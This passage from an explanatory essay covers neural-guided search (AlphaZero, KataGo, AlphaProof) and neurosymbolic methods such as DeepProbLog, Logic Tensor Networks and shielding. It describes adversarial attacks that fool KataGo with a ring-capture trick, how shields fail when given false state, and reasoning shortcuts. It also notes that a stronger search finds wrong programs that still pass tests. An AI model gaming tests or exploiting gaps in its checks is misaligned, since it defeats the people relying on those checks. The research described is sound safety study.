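Suppose that C would win the game. The search ignores it at first because the network gave it a probability of one in a thousand. If the best rival's score stays at about 0.5, the search won't try C until 0.001 × √*N* reaches 0.5, which takes 250,000 visits. If the network then also wrongly scores the resulting position as lost, *Q* stays at 0, and C gets about six tries in the first ten million visits and 63 in the first billion. Real programs differ in the details. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, starts an untried move somewhat below the average for the position instead of at 0, so it would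 reach C sooner. But any search of this kind depends on the network both to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the positions they lead to.

### How the search trains the network

The search can also improve the network. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called this expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, and modelled it on System 1 and System 2. A chess player who analyses many positions develops better intuitions, which guide later analysis towards the right moves. In their method, a network plays games to produce positions, a slow tree search finds good moves in them, and the network learns to predict the moves the search chose. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

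They tested the idea on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They first trained a network to imitate a plain search that ran 10,000 simulated games per move. The network looked no moves ahead, yet it won 87 of 162 games against that search. Using the network to guide the search halved its speed, but the guided search won 97 per cent of games against the plain version. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56 per cent. The extra strength therefore came mainly from better choices about what to examine.

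DeepMind developed the same method independently for AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used a single network that outputs both the move probabilities *p* and an estimate *v* of the result. After each game against itself, the program has a record of the actual result *z* and, for every position, the share of visits π that the search gave each move. Training then reduces

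(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term shrinks as the network predicts results better, and the second as its probabilities approach the search's shares. If the search in the example ended with 60 per cent of its visits on B, training would push B's probability up from 0.3 towards 0.6.

After three days of training on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The team then trained a larger network for 40 days and tested it with and without search. The network was rated 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Taken literally, this gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search.

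Without search, the network was still nearly as strong as the first AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion in 2015 and had a rating of 3,144 with search. Training had built much of the benefit of search into the network's immediate judgement, which fits the evidence of planning inside Leela's network.

The method also worked beyond Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which started with only the rules and learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. In 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million. Chess programmers objected that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish. In 2018, DeepMind published a longer match in which AlphaZero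 won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six.

Anyone can check that AlphaZero's moves obey the rules, but, as Chiatti and colleagues point out, the choice among the legal moves stays opaque.

### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

The example of move C shows how a blind spot in the network could limit the search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for real cases in KataGo, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained an opponent only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. Like any player, the opponent could only place stones or pass, but it could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

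The first opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This opponent won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped the attack completely, so the researchers trained another opponent against KataGo with the rule added.

That opponent found a deeper weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The opponent builds a small group and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

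The opponent is a poor Go player that amateurs can beat. Its trick is simple enough for people to use. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and then won 14 of 15 against a strong KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help.

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the opponent still won most games. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo already plays well above the level of the best humans at 4,096 visits per move, and the opponent won 97 per cent of games against it at that setting. It won 82 per cent at a million visits and 72 per cent at ten million, though each of these figures comes from only 50 games. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

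The researchers also examined the last position in some of KataGo's lost games from which it could still have won. In ten positions where it had chosen a losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But those games were against an earlier opponent that had trained against less search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

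These failures differ a little from the example of move C, where the network gave the winning move too low a probability. KataGo seems mainly to misjudge positions. If the network scores nearly every continuation as a win, the one move that would save the ring looks no better than the others. The search can correct this only when it reaches positions so close to the capture that the network scores them correctly. This would explain why extra search helps and why the opponent can respond by setting longer traps. The stronger opponent's traps took 8.4 moves to close on average, compared with 6.4 for the earlier opponent's.

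A program playing a copy of itself is unlikely to discover the ring trick, because the trick needs a long series of moves that are bad against anyone who sees it coming. Training by self-play was supposed to remove such weaknesses, since any trick that works against the program should also work for it. AlphaGo Zero even adds random noise to the network's probabilities during training, so that the search sometimes tries moves with low probabilities, but this is unlikely to produce the whole series.

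In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, each time training new opponents against the defended program. KataGo's developer had used the first since December 2022, starting a small fraction of the program's training games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. The second was an arms race of nine rounds, in which the researchers alternately trained KataGo against the latest opponent and trained a new opponent against KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different network design, in case the weakness came from the design that KataGo and similar programs share.

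| Defence | New opponent's method | Visits per move | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example positions, December 2023 | Trick with repeated positions | 512 | 91% |
| Example positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Example positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the last opponent | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separate opponent | Ring | 512 | 81% |
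| Nine rounds, against a separate opponent | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. KataGo learned to beat any particular opponent it had trained against, and the 4 per cent result shows that training and search together can defeat a new one. But the separate opponent still used less than 5 per cent of the computing power that had gone into the defended program. To a human player, most of the successful attacks were small variations on the same trick and no harder to stop than the original.

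The third result makes a quick repair less likely, because it rules out the most obvious cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play. They also point out that Go should be an easy place to make a program robust, since the rules are exact, an attacker has few options on each turn, and the program is far stronger than any human. If a network's errors persist even in Go, adding search to a network elsewhere is unlikely to remove Case's worry about systems that fail in new situations.

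### A proof checker in place of the rules

Mathematical proofs can be checked more reliably than moves in Go, where nobody can confirm mid-game that a move is the best one. A proof checker, such as the kernel of the Lean proof language, is a small program that accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid. A search for proofs can therefore make any number of bad guesses without producing a false theorem, provided the checker works.

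Google DeepMind announced AlphaGeometry in January 2024. It has its own geometry engine, which applies fixed rules to the known facts until nothing new follows. If the engine hasn't reached the conclusion by then, a language model adds something to the diagram and the engine runs again. For example, to prove that a triangle *ABC* with *AB* = *AC* has equal angles at *B* and *C*, the model might add the midpoint *D* of *BC*. Triangles *ABD* and *ACD* then have three pairs of equal sides, so their angles match, and the engine can finish the proof.

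Suggesting a useful point to add to a diagram takes intuition, because there are infinitely many options and no rule for choosing among them. DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry's model on about 100 million proofs that its engine had generated from random diagrams. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The previous best program had solved ten, and the average gold medallist solved about 26.

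AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024 and described in detail in 2025, is closer to AlphaZero. Instead of a board position, it has a list of statements still to prove, and each move is a step in Lean. Lean rejects an invalid step and otherwise returns what remains to be proved, and the program wins when nothing remains.

For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the program can write the numbers as 2*k* and 2*m*, then has to name a whole number that doubles to 2*k* + 2*m*. If it names *k* + *m*, simple algebra completes the proof. If it names *k* × *m*, Lean accepts the step, but the program then has to prove a statement that is false in general. Lean can't identify this as a bad choice, so a network has to judge which steps look promising, as it does in Go. AlphaProof learned to do this by searching for proofs of tens of millions of statements and training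 on the proofs it found.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. An improved AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. This comparison favors the programs, because some solutions took up to three days, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. Neither program solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

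People also had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and the checker can't tell whether a translation is right. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the translator has declared both to be natural numbers. The claim that *a* − *b* is never negative is false in ordinary arithmetic, but a careless translation makes it provable. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, make the general point that a guarantee covers what a user wants only if the formal specification captures it. For an Olympiad problem this is a manageable risk, since the statement is a few lines long and a mathematician can read it. (The guarantee also covers only the theorem, and not the behaviour of the AI system that proved it.)

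### Tasks without exact rules or a reliable test

All these programs rely on exact rules and a reliable test of success, which most work lacks. The search needs the rules to work out what an action would lead to without taking it. Without a reliable test, the network learns to predict the wrong thing. Both must also take little computation to apply, because training can involve millions of games. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million against itself.

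Some useful problems outside games and proofs meet these conditions. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor used the same approach to look for ways to multiply grids of numbers with fewer multiplications. A computer can check any proposed method exactly, and AlphaTensor found several that need fewer multiplications than the best methods known before.

Search guided by a neural network needs a way to test its results more than it needs exact rules. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns from experience to predict the consequences of its moves and uses those predictions to search. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and learned dozens of Atari video games. But it still needed a score to learn from and an enormous amount of practice in games where mistakes did no harm.

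A household robot has neither exact rules nor a reliable test. It could learn to predict what happens when it tips a table, but its predictions will be worst for objects it has rarely encountered, and it can't practice by breaking millions of them. A doctor can't try a treatment on the same patient a thousand times, and may wait years to learn whether it worked. People often disagree about what would count as success for a legal argument or a company's strategy.

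Computer programming falls in between. A system can run its code any number of times to see exactly what it does, and it can use automated tests to judge the result. However, the tests cover only what somebody thought to include. A stronger search will therefore find correct programs more often, but it will also find more incorrect ones that pass, for the same reason that the delivery robot did more harm the better it maximised speed.

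## Logical rules inside neural learning (2018 to 2026)

AlphaZero and AlphaProof relied on complete sets of rules for their small domains. In most work, people know only a few exact rules. An accountant knows that the total on an invoice equals the sum of its lines, and the owner of a household robot knows that the robot mustn't drive down the stairs. Researchers in neurosymbolic AI look for ways to use such partial knowledge, either while a network learns or when a program acts on the network's output.

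### What counts as neurosymbolic

These researchers disagree about the boundaries of their field. In a 2020 lecture, the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted combinations of neural networks and symbols into six types.

| How the parts combine | Example |
|---|---|
| A network takes in symbols and puts out symbols | Language models such as GPT-3 |
| A symbolic program calls a network | AlphaGo |
| A network turns raw data into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons with them | A program that answers questions about pictures |
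| A symbolic program produces or labels a network's training data | A network trained on problems that an algebra program has solved |
| Designers build a network out of logical rules | Logic Tensor Networks |
| A network contains a symbolic reasoner | Networks designed to carry out temporal logic |

The types overlap. AlphaGeometry fits both the second and fourth rows because its engine calls a language model when it gets stuck and also produced that model's training examples.

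Marra, Dumančić and colleagues drew a much narrower boundary in *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They considered only systems whose symbols are statements in formal logic, and compared 22 of them on seven points, such as the kind of logic and whether a system learns the rules themselves or only the numbers attached to them. The most useful point is how a system uses a rule such as "if there is a burglary, the alarm sounds". Some systems use it as a step in a proof, going from the burglary to the alarm. Others use it as a constraint that only rules out a burglary with a silent alarm. A constraint has no direction, so a silent alarm also counts as evidence against a burglary.

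*Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defines the symbolic side more broadly, as anything based on explicit symbol manipulation. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano's review of symbolic ways of explaining neural networks also includes methods that work in the opposite direction and extract rules from a network after training.

Chiatti and colleagues have the widest definition. Their RAIL principles, published in August 2026, place an AI system on four scales:

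- Reasoning runs from the implicit pattern-matching of a plain language model to formal proof.
- Assurances run from networks trained without any stated requirement, through requirements that training merely encourages, to designs that can't violate them.
- Interfacing is about what people and the system can communicate to each other, and runs from lists of numbers that nobody can read to logical statements.
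- Learning runs from programs that learn nothing, through networks that learn only from data, to systems that also revise their own rules.

Chiatti and colleagues accept any computer program as the symbolic part, so they count AlphaGo, language models that call tools, and networks trained to satisfy the equations of physics as neurosymbolic systems. AlphaGo does well on interfacing in only one direction, since a user can give it new rules but it can't explain a move. They concede that their scales are only qualitative, so two engineers could rate the same system differently.

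Case's third claim is that nobody knows how to unite logic and intuition. Whether this is true depends on how one defines uniting them. By the RAIL definition, DeepMind had done it by 2016. If the definition includes only systems that apply formal logic to a neural network's perceptual output, the successes are much smaller, and AlphaGo's victories are not evidence of them.

Colelough and Regli (2025) reviewed 167 papers on neurosymbolic AI, selected from 1,428 search results. A paper could count under more than one topic. Learning and inference appeared in 63 per cent of the papers, knowledge representation in 44 per cent, logic and reasoning in 35 per cent, and explainability and trustworthiness in 28 per cent. Only 5 per cent dealt with meta-cognition, a system's monitoring of its own reasoning. The true share may be even lower, because the review excluded papers without public code unless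 they were about meta-cognition. The figure for explainability and trustworthiness also seems low to me, given how often advocates recommend neurosymbolic AI as the way to build systems that people can trust.

### Learning to read digits from their sums

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) uses a rule as a step in a proof. It extends ProbLog, a programming language in which facts have probabilities, by letting neural networks supply some of those probabilities. Its best-known experiment uses pairs of handwritten digits, each labeled with the correct sum but not with the individual digits.

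The network takes one picture at a time and outputs a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. A person writes the rule for addition. Suppose the network outputs 0.8 for 3 and 0.2 for 8 on picture A, and 0.7 for 5 and 0.3 for 0 on picture B. There are then four possible pairs of digits.

| A | B | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
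| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
| 8 | 5 | 13 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |

Two of them add up to 8, so the probability that the sum is 8 is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62.

Training raises the probability of the correct sum. If the correct sum is 8, the combination of 3 and 5 accounts for 0.56 of its 0.62 probability, or about 90 per cent. Training therefore pushes the network's probability that A is a 3 from 0.8 towards 0.9, and its probability that B is a 5 from 0.7 towards 0.9. If the correct sum is 13, the program's best guess was wrong, and only 8 and 5 fit. The error in the sum then trains the digit reader, pushing it strongly towards reading A as an 8.

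To make these corrections, the program must calculate how much each of the network's outputs affects the result. It does this by carrying a probability and its rate of change with respect to that output through each step. For "A is a 3" they are (0.8, 1). Multiplying by B's 0.7 gives (0.56, 0.7), and adding the other combination gives (0.62, 0.7). Raising the first probability by 0.01 would therefore raise the probability of the correct sum by 0.007. The program passes these rates to the network's ordinary training procedure, which adjusts the weights. The network can therefore be trained without building addition into it or giving the logical part information about its weights.

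Adding the probabilities works here because the pictures can't show both combinations at once. In another of Manhaeve and colleagues' examples, an alarm sounds if there is a burglary (0.1) or an earthquake (0.2). Both might happen, so the probability of an alarm is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 rather than 0.3. DeepProbLog therefore collects the rules and facts relevant to a question, turns them into one formula, and rewrites it as a diagram that separates overlapping cases. The diagram can become enormous when the rules are complicated.

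Manhaeve and colleagues compared the DeepProbLog program with a plain network that took in both pictures and chose among the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog reached a higher accuracy within a few thousand training steps, while the plain network learned much more slowly. That isn't very surprising, because the plain network had to learn addition as well as how to recognise digits. I find it more impressive that, after a small change to the rules, a model trained on one-digit numbers could add three-digit numbers. It was somewhat less accurate, because it had to read six digits correctly instead of two. A model that reads 98 per cent of digits correctly will get two right about 96 per cent of the time, but six about 89 per cent.

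DeepProbLog can also fill in part of a procedure. In one test, a person wrote a sorting routine that repeatedly compares neighbouring numbers, but left open when to swap them. DeepProbLog learned the missing step from examples of unsorted and sorted lists. After training only on lists of two numbers, it sorted lists of 64 without a mistake. Training time rose steeply with list length, from 11 seconds for lists of two numbers to 245 seconds for lists of six.

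DeepProbLog enforces its rules by applying them every time it answers, so it can never count a 3 and a 5 as support for a sum of 9. A person can also trace an answer back to the digits behind it. But Marra and colleagues point out in a 2026 workshop paper that such a trace explains the symbolic calculation, not how the network arrived at its symbols. The rule does not guarantee that the network read the digits correctly, and wrong readings can even produce the right sum, which is known as a reasoning shortcut.

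### Rules as penalties

*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) used rules as constraints. Its networks output a truth value between 0 and 1 for statements such as "this object is a vase", and the system calculates from these values how true a whole rule is. In a common version, "not *a*" is 1 − *a*, "*a* and *b*" is *ab*, "*a* or *b*" is *a* + *b* − *ab*, and "if *a* then *b*" is 1 − *a* + *ab*. Here is the rule that every vase is fragile, applied to three objects.

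| Object | Vase | Fragile | If vase, then fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.92 |

The system then combines the last column into one value for "every". *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), which applies the method to records such as loan applications, gives the formula

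1 − ((1/*n*) Σ (1 − *u*ᵢ)^*p*)^(1/*p*),

where *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the values for the separate objects. With *p* = 1 this is their average, 0.72. With *p* = 2 it is 0.58, and with *p* = 10 it is 0.35. As *p* grows, the result approaches the worst single value, 0.28, so *p* sets how heavily one exception counts against the rule.

Training adjusts the weights to make all the rules and any labelled examples as true as possible. For object 1, it can make the rule truer by raising "fragile" or by lowering "vase". A small rise in "fragile" makes the rule truer by 0.9 times the rise, and a small fall in "vase" makes it truer by 0.8 times the fall. The rule therefore pushes "vase" down almost as strongly as it pushes "fragile" up, and only the labelled vases keep the network from classifying the object as not a vase.

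*NeuPSL* (2022) describes Logic Tensor Networks as relaxing logical constraints into a loss function, the measure of error that training is designed to reduce. Training therefore makes the networks more likely to follow the rules but doesn't guarantee that they will. A trained network can still classify a new object as a vase but not as fragile. However, a user can check how well the network follows a rule on a given set of objects by querying how true the rule is across them.

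In 2018, Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced semantic loss, a related method that uses probabilities instead of degrees of truth. The network outputs a probability for each of several yes-or-no facts. The method treats the facts as independent and adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that satisfy the rule. The penalty is the negative logarithm of this total.

Suppose the rule is that a picture belongs to exactly one of three categories, and the network outputs 0.8 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for vase. The probability of cat alone is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504. Dog alone has 0.054 and vase alone 0.014, so the total is 0.572 and the penalty is about 0.56. Outputs of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would reduce the penalty to 0.04.

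Developers can calculate this penalty without labelling the picture, so they can use it to train the network on unlabelled data. But the penalty would be just as low if the network confidently called the cat a dog, so developers multiply it by a weight and add it to the ordinary error on labelled examples.

Semantic loss follows ordinary logic more closely than Logic Tensor Networks do. The statement "this is a vase or it isn't" is always true, so its semantic loss is zero. With the arithmetic above, the same statement about object 1 has a truth value of 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.91, and training would try to raise it. But *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) explains that semantic loss handles only propositional logic, whose statements are about a fixed list of facts. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks can state a single rule that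 covers every object.

Both methods share a weakness that Marra and colleagues attribute to penalties in general, which is that training can trade them off against other objectives. If breaking a rule on some pictures adds 0.1 to the penalty but reduces the ordinary error by 0.3, training will favour breaking it. Even a network that follows the rule on every training example may break it on a new one.

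### Blocking actions that break a rule

Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed shielding for reinforcement learning in 2018. A shield is a separate program between the network and the world. When the network proposes an action, the shield lets it through if it satisfies a written safety requirement and otherwise substitutes a safe action.

The check must look further ahead than the next moment. Suppose a robot is 7 metres from a staircase and moving at 3 metres per step. In each step it can speed up by 1, hold its speed or brake by 1, and then travels at the new speed. A robot moving at speed *v* needs (*v* − 1) + (*v* − 2) + … + 1 metres to stop, and this must be less than its distance from the stairs.

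| Action | New speed | New distance | Needed to stop | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 4 | 3 | 6 | No |
| Hold | 3 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Brake | 2 | 5 | 1 | Yes |

Speeding up would not take the robot over the edge in this step, but nothing it did afterwards could keep it from falling. In more complex cases, a program finds states like this by working backwards. It starts with a set of unsafe states, such as lying at the bottom of the stairs. It then adds every state in which each available action might lead into the set, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield blocks any action that could lead into the final set.

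The network learns from rewards as usual, and the shield stays fixed. The shield can also operate during training, so the robot doesn't have to fall down the stairs while it learns. But it may then never learn that falling is bad, so I would expect trouble if somebody later removed the shield.

Shielding enforces compliance no matter how strange the network's proposals are. It does not require anyone to understand the network, which answers Case's worry about verification. However, the guarantee depends on several assumptions.

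The shield's guarantee assumes that the shield receives the true state of the world. If the robot is 6 metres from the stairs but its sensor reports 8, the shield will let it hold its speed at 3. It is then 3 metres away and needs 3 metres to stop, so it will go over the edge even if it brakes immediately. If a neural network estimates the distance from a camera picture, the guarantee is only as reliable as that network. The shield also needs a correct description of what actions do. On a wet floor, braking might reduce the speed by less than 1 per step.

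Marra and colleagues write that uncertainty of this kind may call for probabilistic guarantees, and that reasoning about a longer future can require much more computation. Under a probabilistic guarantee, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of readings. If each reading has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerously wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error in 10,000 readings is about 63 per cent.

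The shield also enforces only what someone has written down. This shield's requirement mentions only the stairs, so the robot could still tip the table and break the vase. Shielding is therefore most useful where a few disasters are easy to define, and it helps little with a household robot whose owner cares about many small things.

The same idea works for outputs other than actions. Chiatti and colleagues describe shield layers, which give zero probability to any output that breaks a rule. They can, for instance, make a language model's output fit a required grammar. In the example with three categories, such a layer would keep only the three allowed combinations and divide their probabilities by 0.572. Cat would then have a probability of 0.88, and the system could never answer "cat and dog".

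### A comparison of three frameworks

Published results for these methods are hard to compare. *Benchmarking in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026) sorts popular systems into three groups by how they use logic, and reports that researchers choose tasks for each group that reflect its strengths. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, gave the same four tasks to DeepProbLog and two other systems.

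One of these, Scallop, works much like DeepProbLog but can discard all but the most probable proofs. If it kept just one proof in the digit example, it would put the probability of 8 at 0.56 instead of 0.62. The other, DomiKnowS, treats rules mostly as constraints. It can penalise violations during training and can also use an optimisation program to force the final answers to obey the rules.

The tasks were small. Besides adding digits, the systems had to learn from artificial data who is a person and who works where, given only whether certain combined statements were true. They also had to learn properties of lists of six numbers, such as whether the sum is positive, from similar hints, and to say whether a simple picture shows a red shape above a blue circle. The table gives the training time per example and the memory used.

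| Task | DeepProbLog | Scallop | DomiKnowS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | 5.8 ms, 740 MB | 6.5 ms, 581 MB | 37.7 ms, 574 MB |
| People and places | 20.7 ms, 3,767 MB | 1.5 ms, 297 MB | 14.9 ms, 577 MB |
| Lists of numbers | 5.5 ms, 1,588 MB | 0.9 ms, 345 MB | 77.5 ms, 1,039 MB |
| Red above blue | 755.1 ms, 1,346 MB | 13.2 ms, 768 MB | 81.0 ms, 1,413 MB |

DeepProbLog was the fastest by a small margin at adding digits, the task its designers made famous, but it was 57 times slower than Scallop on the pictures, probably because it considers every case exactly. A picture with five objects has 20 ordered pairs, and any one or several of them could make the answer yes. At 755 milliseconds per example, DeepProbLog would take more than ten days to make a single pass through the 1.2 million photographs that AlexNet trained on.

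These figures measure speed and memory rather than accuracy, so they don't show whether Scallop's shortcuts make it miss any correct answers. The tasks are also far simpler than anything a household robot would face.

Sinha and colleagues were equally concerned about the work these systems require of users. For the lists of numbers, a DomiKnowS user has to define in advance every combination of properties that might appear in a question. DeepProbLog users must write their own code to turn raw data into logical queries. For most such systems, somebody also has to write the rules by hand, as Cyc's staff did. Sinha and colleagues hope that language models can take over much of this work, but they warn that the models make things up, so somebody would still have to check the rules.

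## Obstacles to joining rules and learning (2020 to 2026)

A network may attach the wrong meaning to the words in its rules, even if somebody has checked every rule. The rule "stop for pedestrians" is correct, but it won't protect anyone if the network uses its symbol for "pedestrian" to mean something else. In their 2026 workshop paper, Marra and colleagues name two main challenges for neurosymbolic AI: shared meaning between the neural and symbolic parts, and the amount of computation that exact reasoning can take. The paper grew out of discussions at a workshop of CNRS, the French national research organisation, and reports no new experiments, so most of the evidence comes from other sources.

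### Symbols with the wrong meaning

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the problem of meaning its usual name, the symbol grounding problem. Grounding a symbol means connecting it to the things in the world it stands for. Harnad compared a purely symbolic program to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more characters. He suggested that a neural network could learn from examples to recognise simple things such as horses and stripes. The symbols for these things could then be combined to define others, such as "zebra" for a horse with stripes.

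Someone has to label the examples of horses for Harnad's network. Developers of neurosymbolic systems usually hope to avoid such work by labeling only the final answers, as in DeepProbLog's digit sums, and relying on the rules to determine what each symbol means.

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), Emanuele Marconato, Stefano Teso and colleagues discussed how joining rules and learning can fail. Suppose a network reports whether a picture of the road shows a pedestrian and whether it shows a red light, and a written rule tells the car to stop for either. The developers train the network on pictures labelled only with the correct decision. The network may learn to report a red light whenever the picture shows either one, and never to report a pedestrian. The car still makes every decision correctly. But if somebody reuses the network in an ambulance, which may cross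 red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians, the ambulance could drive into a pedestrian because the network reports only a red light.

| On the road | Network reports | Car | Ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Go | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Go (wrong) |
| Both | Red light | Stop | Go (wrong) |

In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) define a reasoning shortcut as a case, like this one, where a system gives accurate answers that obey the rules but has grounded its symbols incorrectly. They point out that a shortcut does no harm to people who want only the answers, but it matters once somebody reuses the symbols or relies on them to understand the system. For example, if the car stopped for a pedestrian and a passenger asked why, it would wrongly cite a red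 light.

A shortcut can also make a proof worthless. A verifier could prove that the ambulance stops whenever the network reports a pedestrian. The proof would be valid, but this network never reports a pedestrian. A shield that gets its symbols from the same network would also miss pedestrians.

Some shortcuts are cruder. In an example from Marra and colleagues, a network reads three pictures of digits, and the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. It can do this by reading every picture as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a network that satisfies "if P then Q" by always denying P. A network could satisfy the earlier rule about fragile vases in the same way, by never reporting a vase.

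Reinforcement learning has shortcuts too. In one game, a player has to reach a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going through a door. A network can swap the symbols for the two objects without losing any reward. The swap causes problems only when a later task requires only the gem.

### Why accuracy does not reveal a shortcut

The number of possible shortcuts in the driving example is easy to work out. Two yes-or-no facts allow four situations: nothing on the road, a pedestrian, a red light, or both. A grounding gives each real situation one of four descriptions, so there are 4⁴ = 256 groundings. Write α(*g*) for the description that the network gives to situation *g*, and β for the decision that the rule draws from a description. A grounding fits the training data perfectly if

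β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every situation *g* in the data.

An empty road must then get the description "nothing", the only one that leads to "go". Each of the other three situations can get any of the three descriptions that lead to "stop", so 3³ = 27 groundings fit, and 26 of them are wrong.

The number of groundings that fit grows quickly. If the network also labels green lights, and the car may go only when there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian, then seven of the eight possible descriptions lead to "stop", so 7⁷ = 823,543 groundings fit.

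Measuring the accuracy of decisions can't distinguish between these groundings, because they all lead to the same decisions. More pictures won't help if the data already include every situation. Training on further tasks may not help either. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which shortcuts persisted while a system learned one task after another, unless the training explicitly rehearsed the symbols.

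The count doesn't measure how often training ends in a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues list many cases from standard research tasks but say the frequency in real applications is hard to judge.

They also describe a theorem, proved by Yang and colleagues in 2024, that rules out any general guarantee that a system with accurate decisions also describes its input accurately. Error here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gives to the truth. Suppose a picture shows a pedestrian and no traffic light, and the network gives a probability of 0.001 to "pedestrian only" and 0.999 to "red light only". Both descriptions lead to "stop", so the system gives the correct decision a probability of 1, and the error in the decision is −ln 1 = 0. The error in the description is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9. If the network gave the true description a probability of one in a million, that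 error would be about 13.8. The error in the description can grow without limit while the error in the decision stays at zero.

The theorem applies unless every decision in the data singles out one description. The test is to average, over the data, the number of descriptions each decision rules out. In the two-fact example, "go" rules out three of the four descriptions and "stop" rules out one, so the average is 2 if both decisions are equally common. For the theorem not to apply, the average would have to be 3, one less than the number of descriptions.

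This result shows only that a network with perfect decisions and badly wrong symbols exists, not that training will find it. It also assumes a network flexible enough to learn any grounding. That assumption fails for DeepProbLog's digit sums, where the network reads one picture at a time, so its reading of one digit can't depend on the other. If the data include every pair of digits, two pictures of a 4 must add up to 8, which forces the network to read a 4 as a 4. The same reasoning applies to the other nine digits, so the full task has no shortcuts of this kind.

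### Remedies and what they cost

The shortcuts return when there is less data. Suppose the network learns from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 groundings fit both sums. One of them maps 4 to 3, 5 to 6, 3 to 1 and 2 to 4. The developers can narrow the choice by adding various things to the training.

| Added to the training | Groundings that fit |
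|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Reconstruction | 36 |
| Whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The product of the two digits | 4 |
| The product, and whether the first is larger | 1 |
| Two more sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

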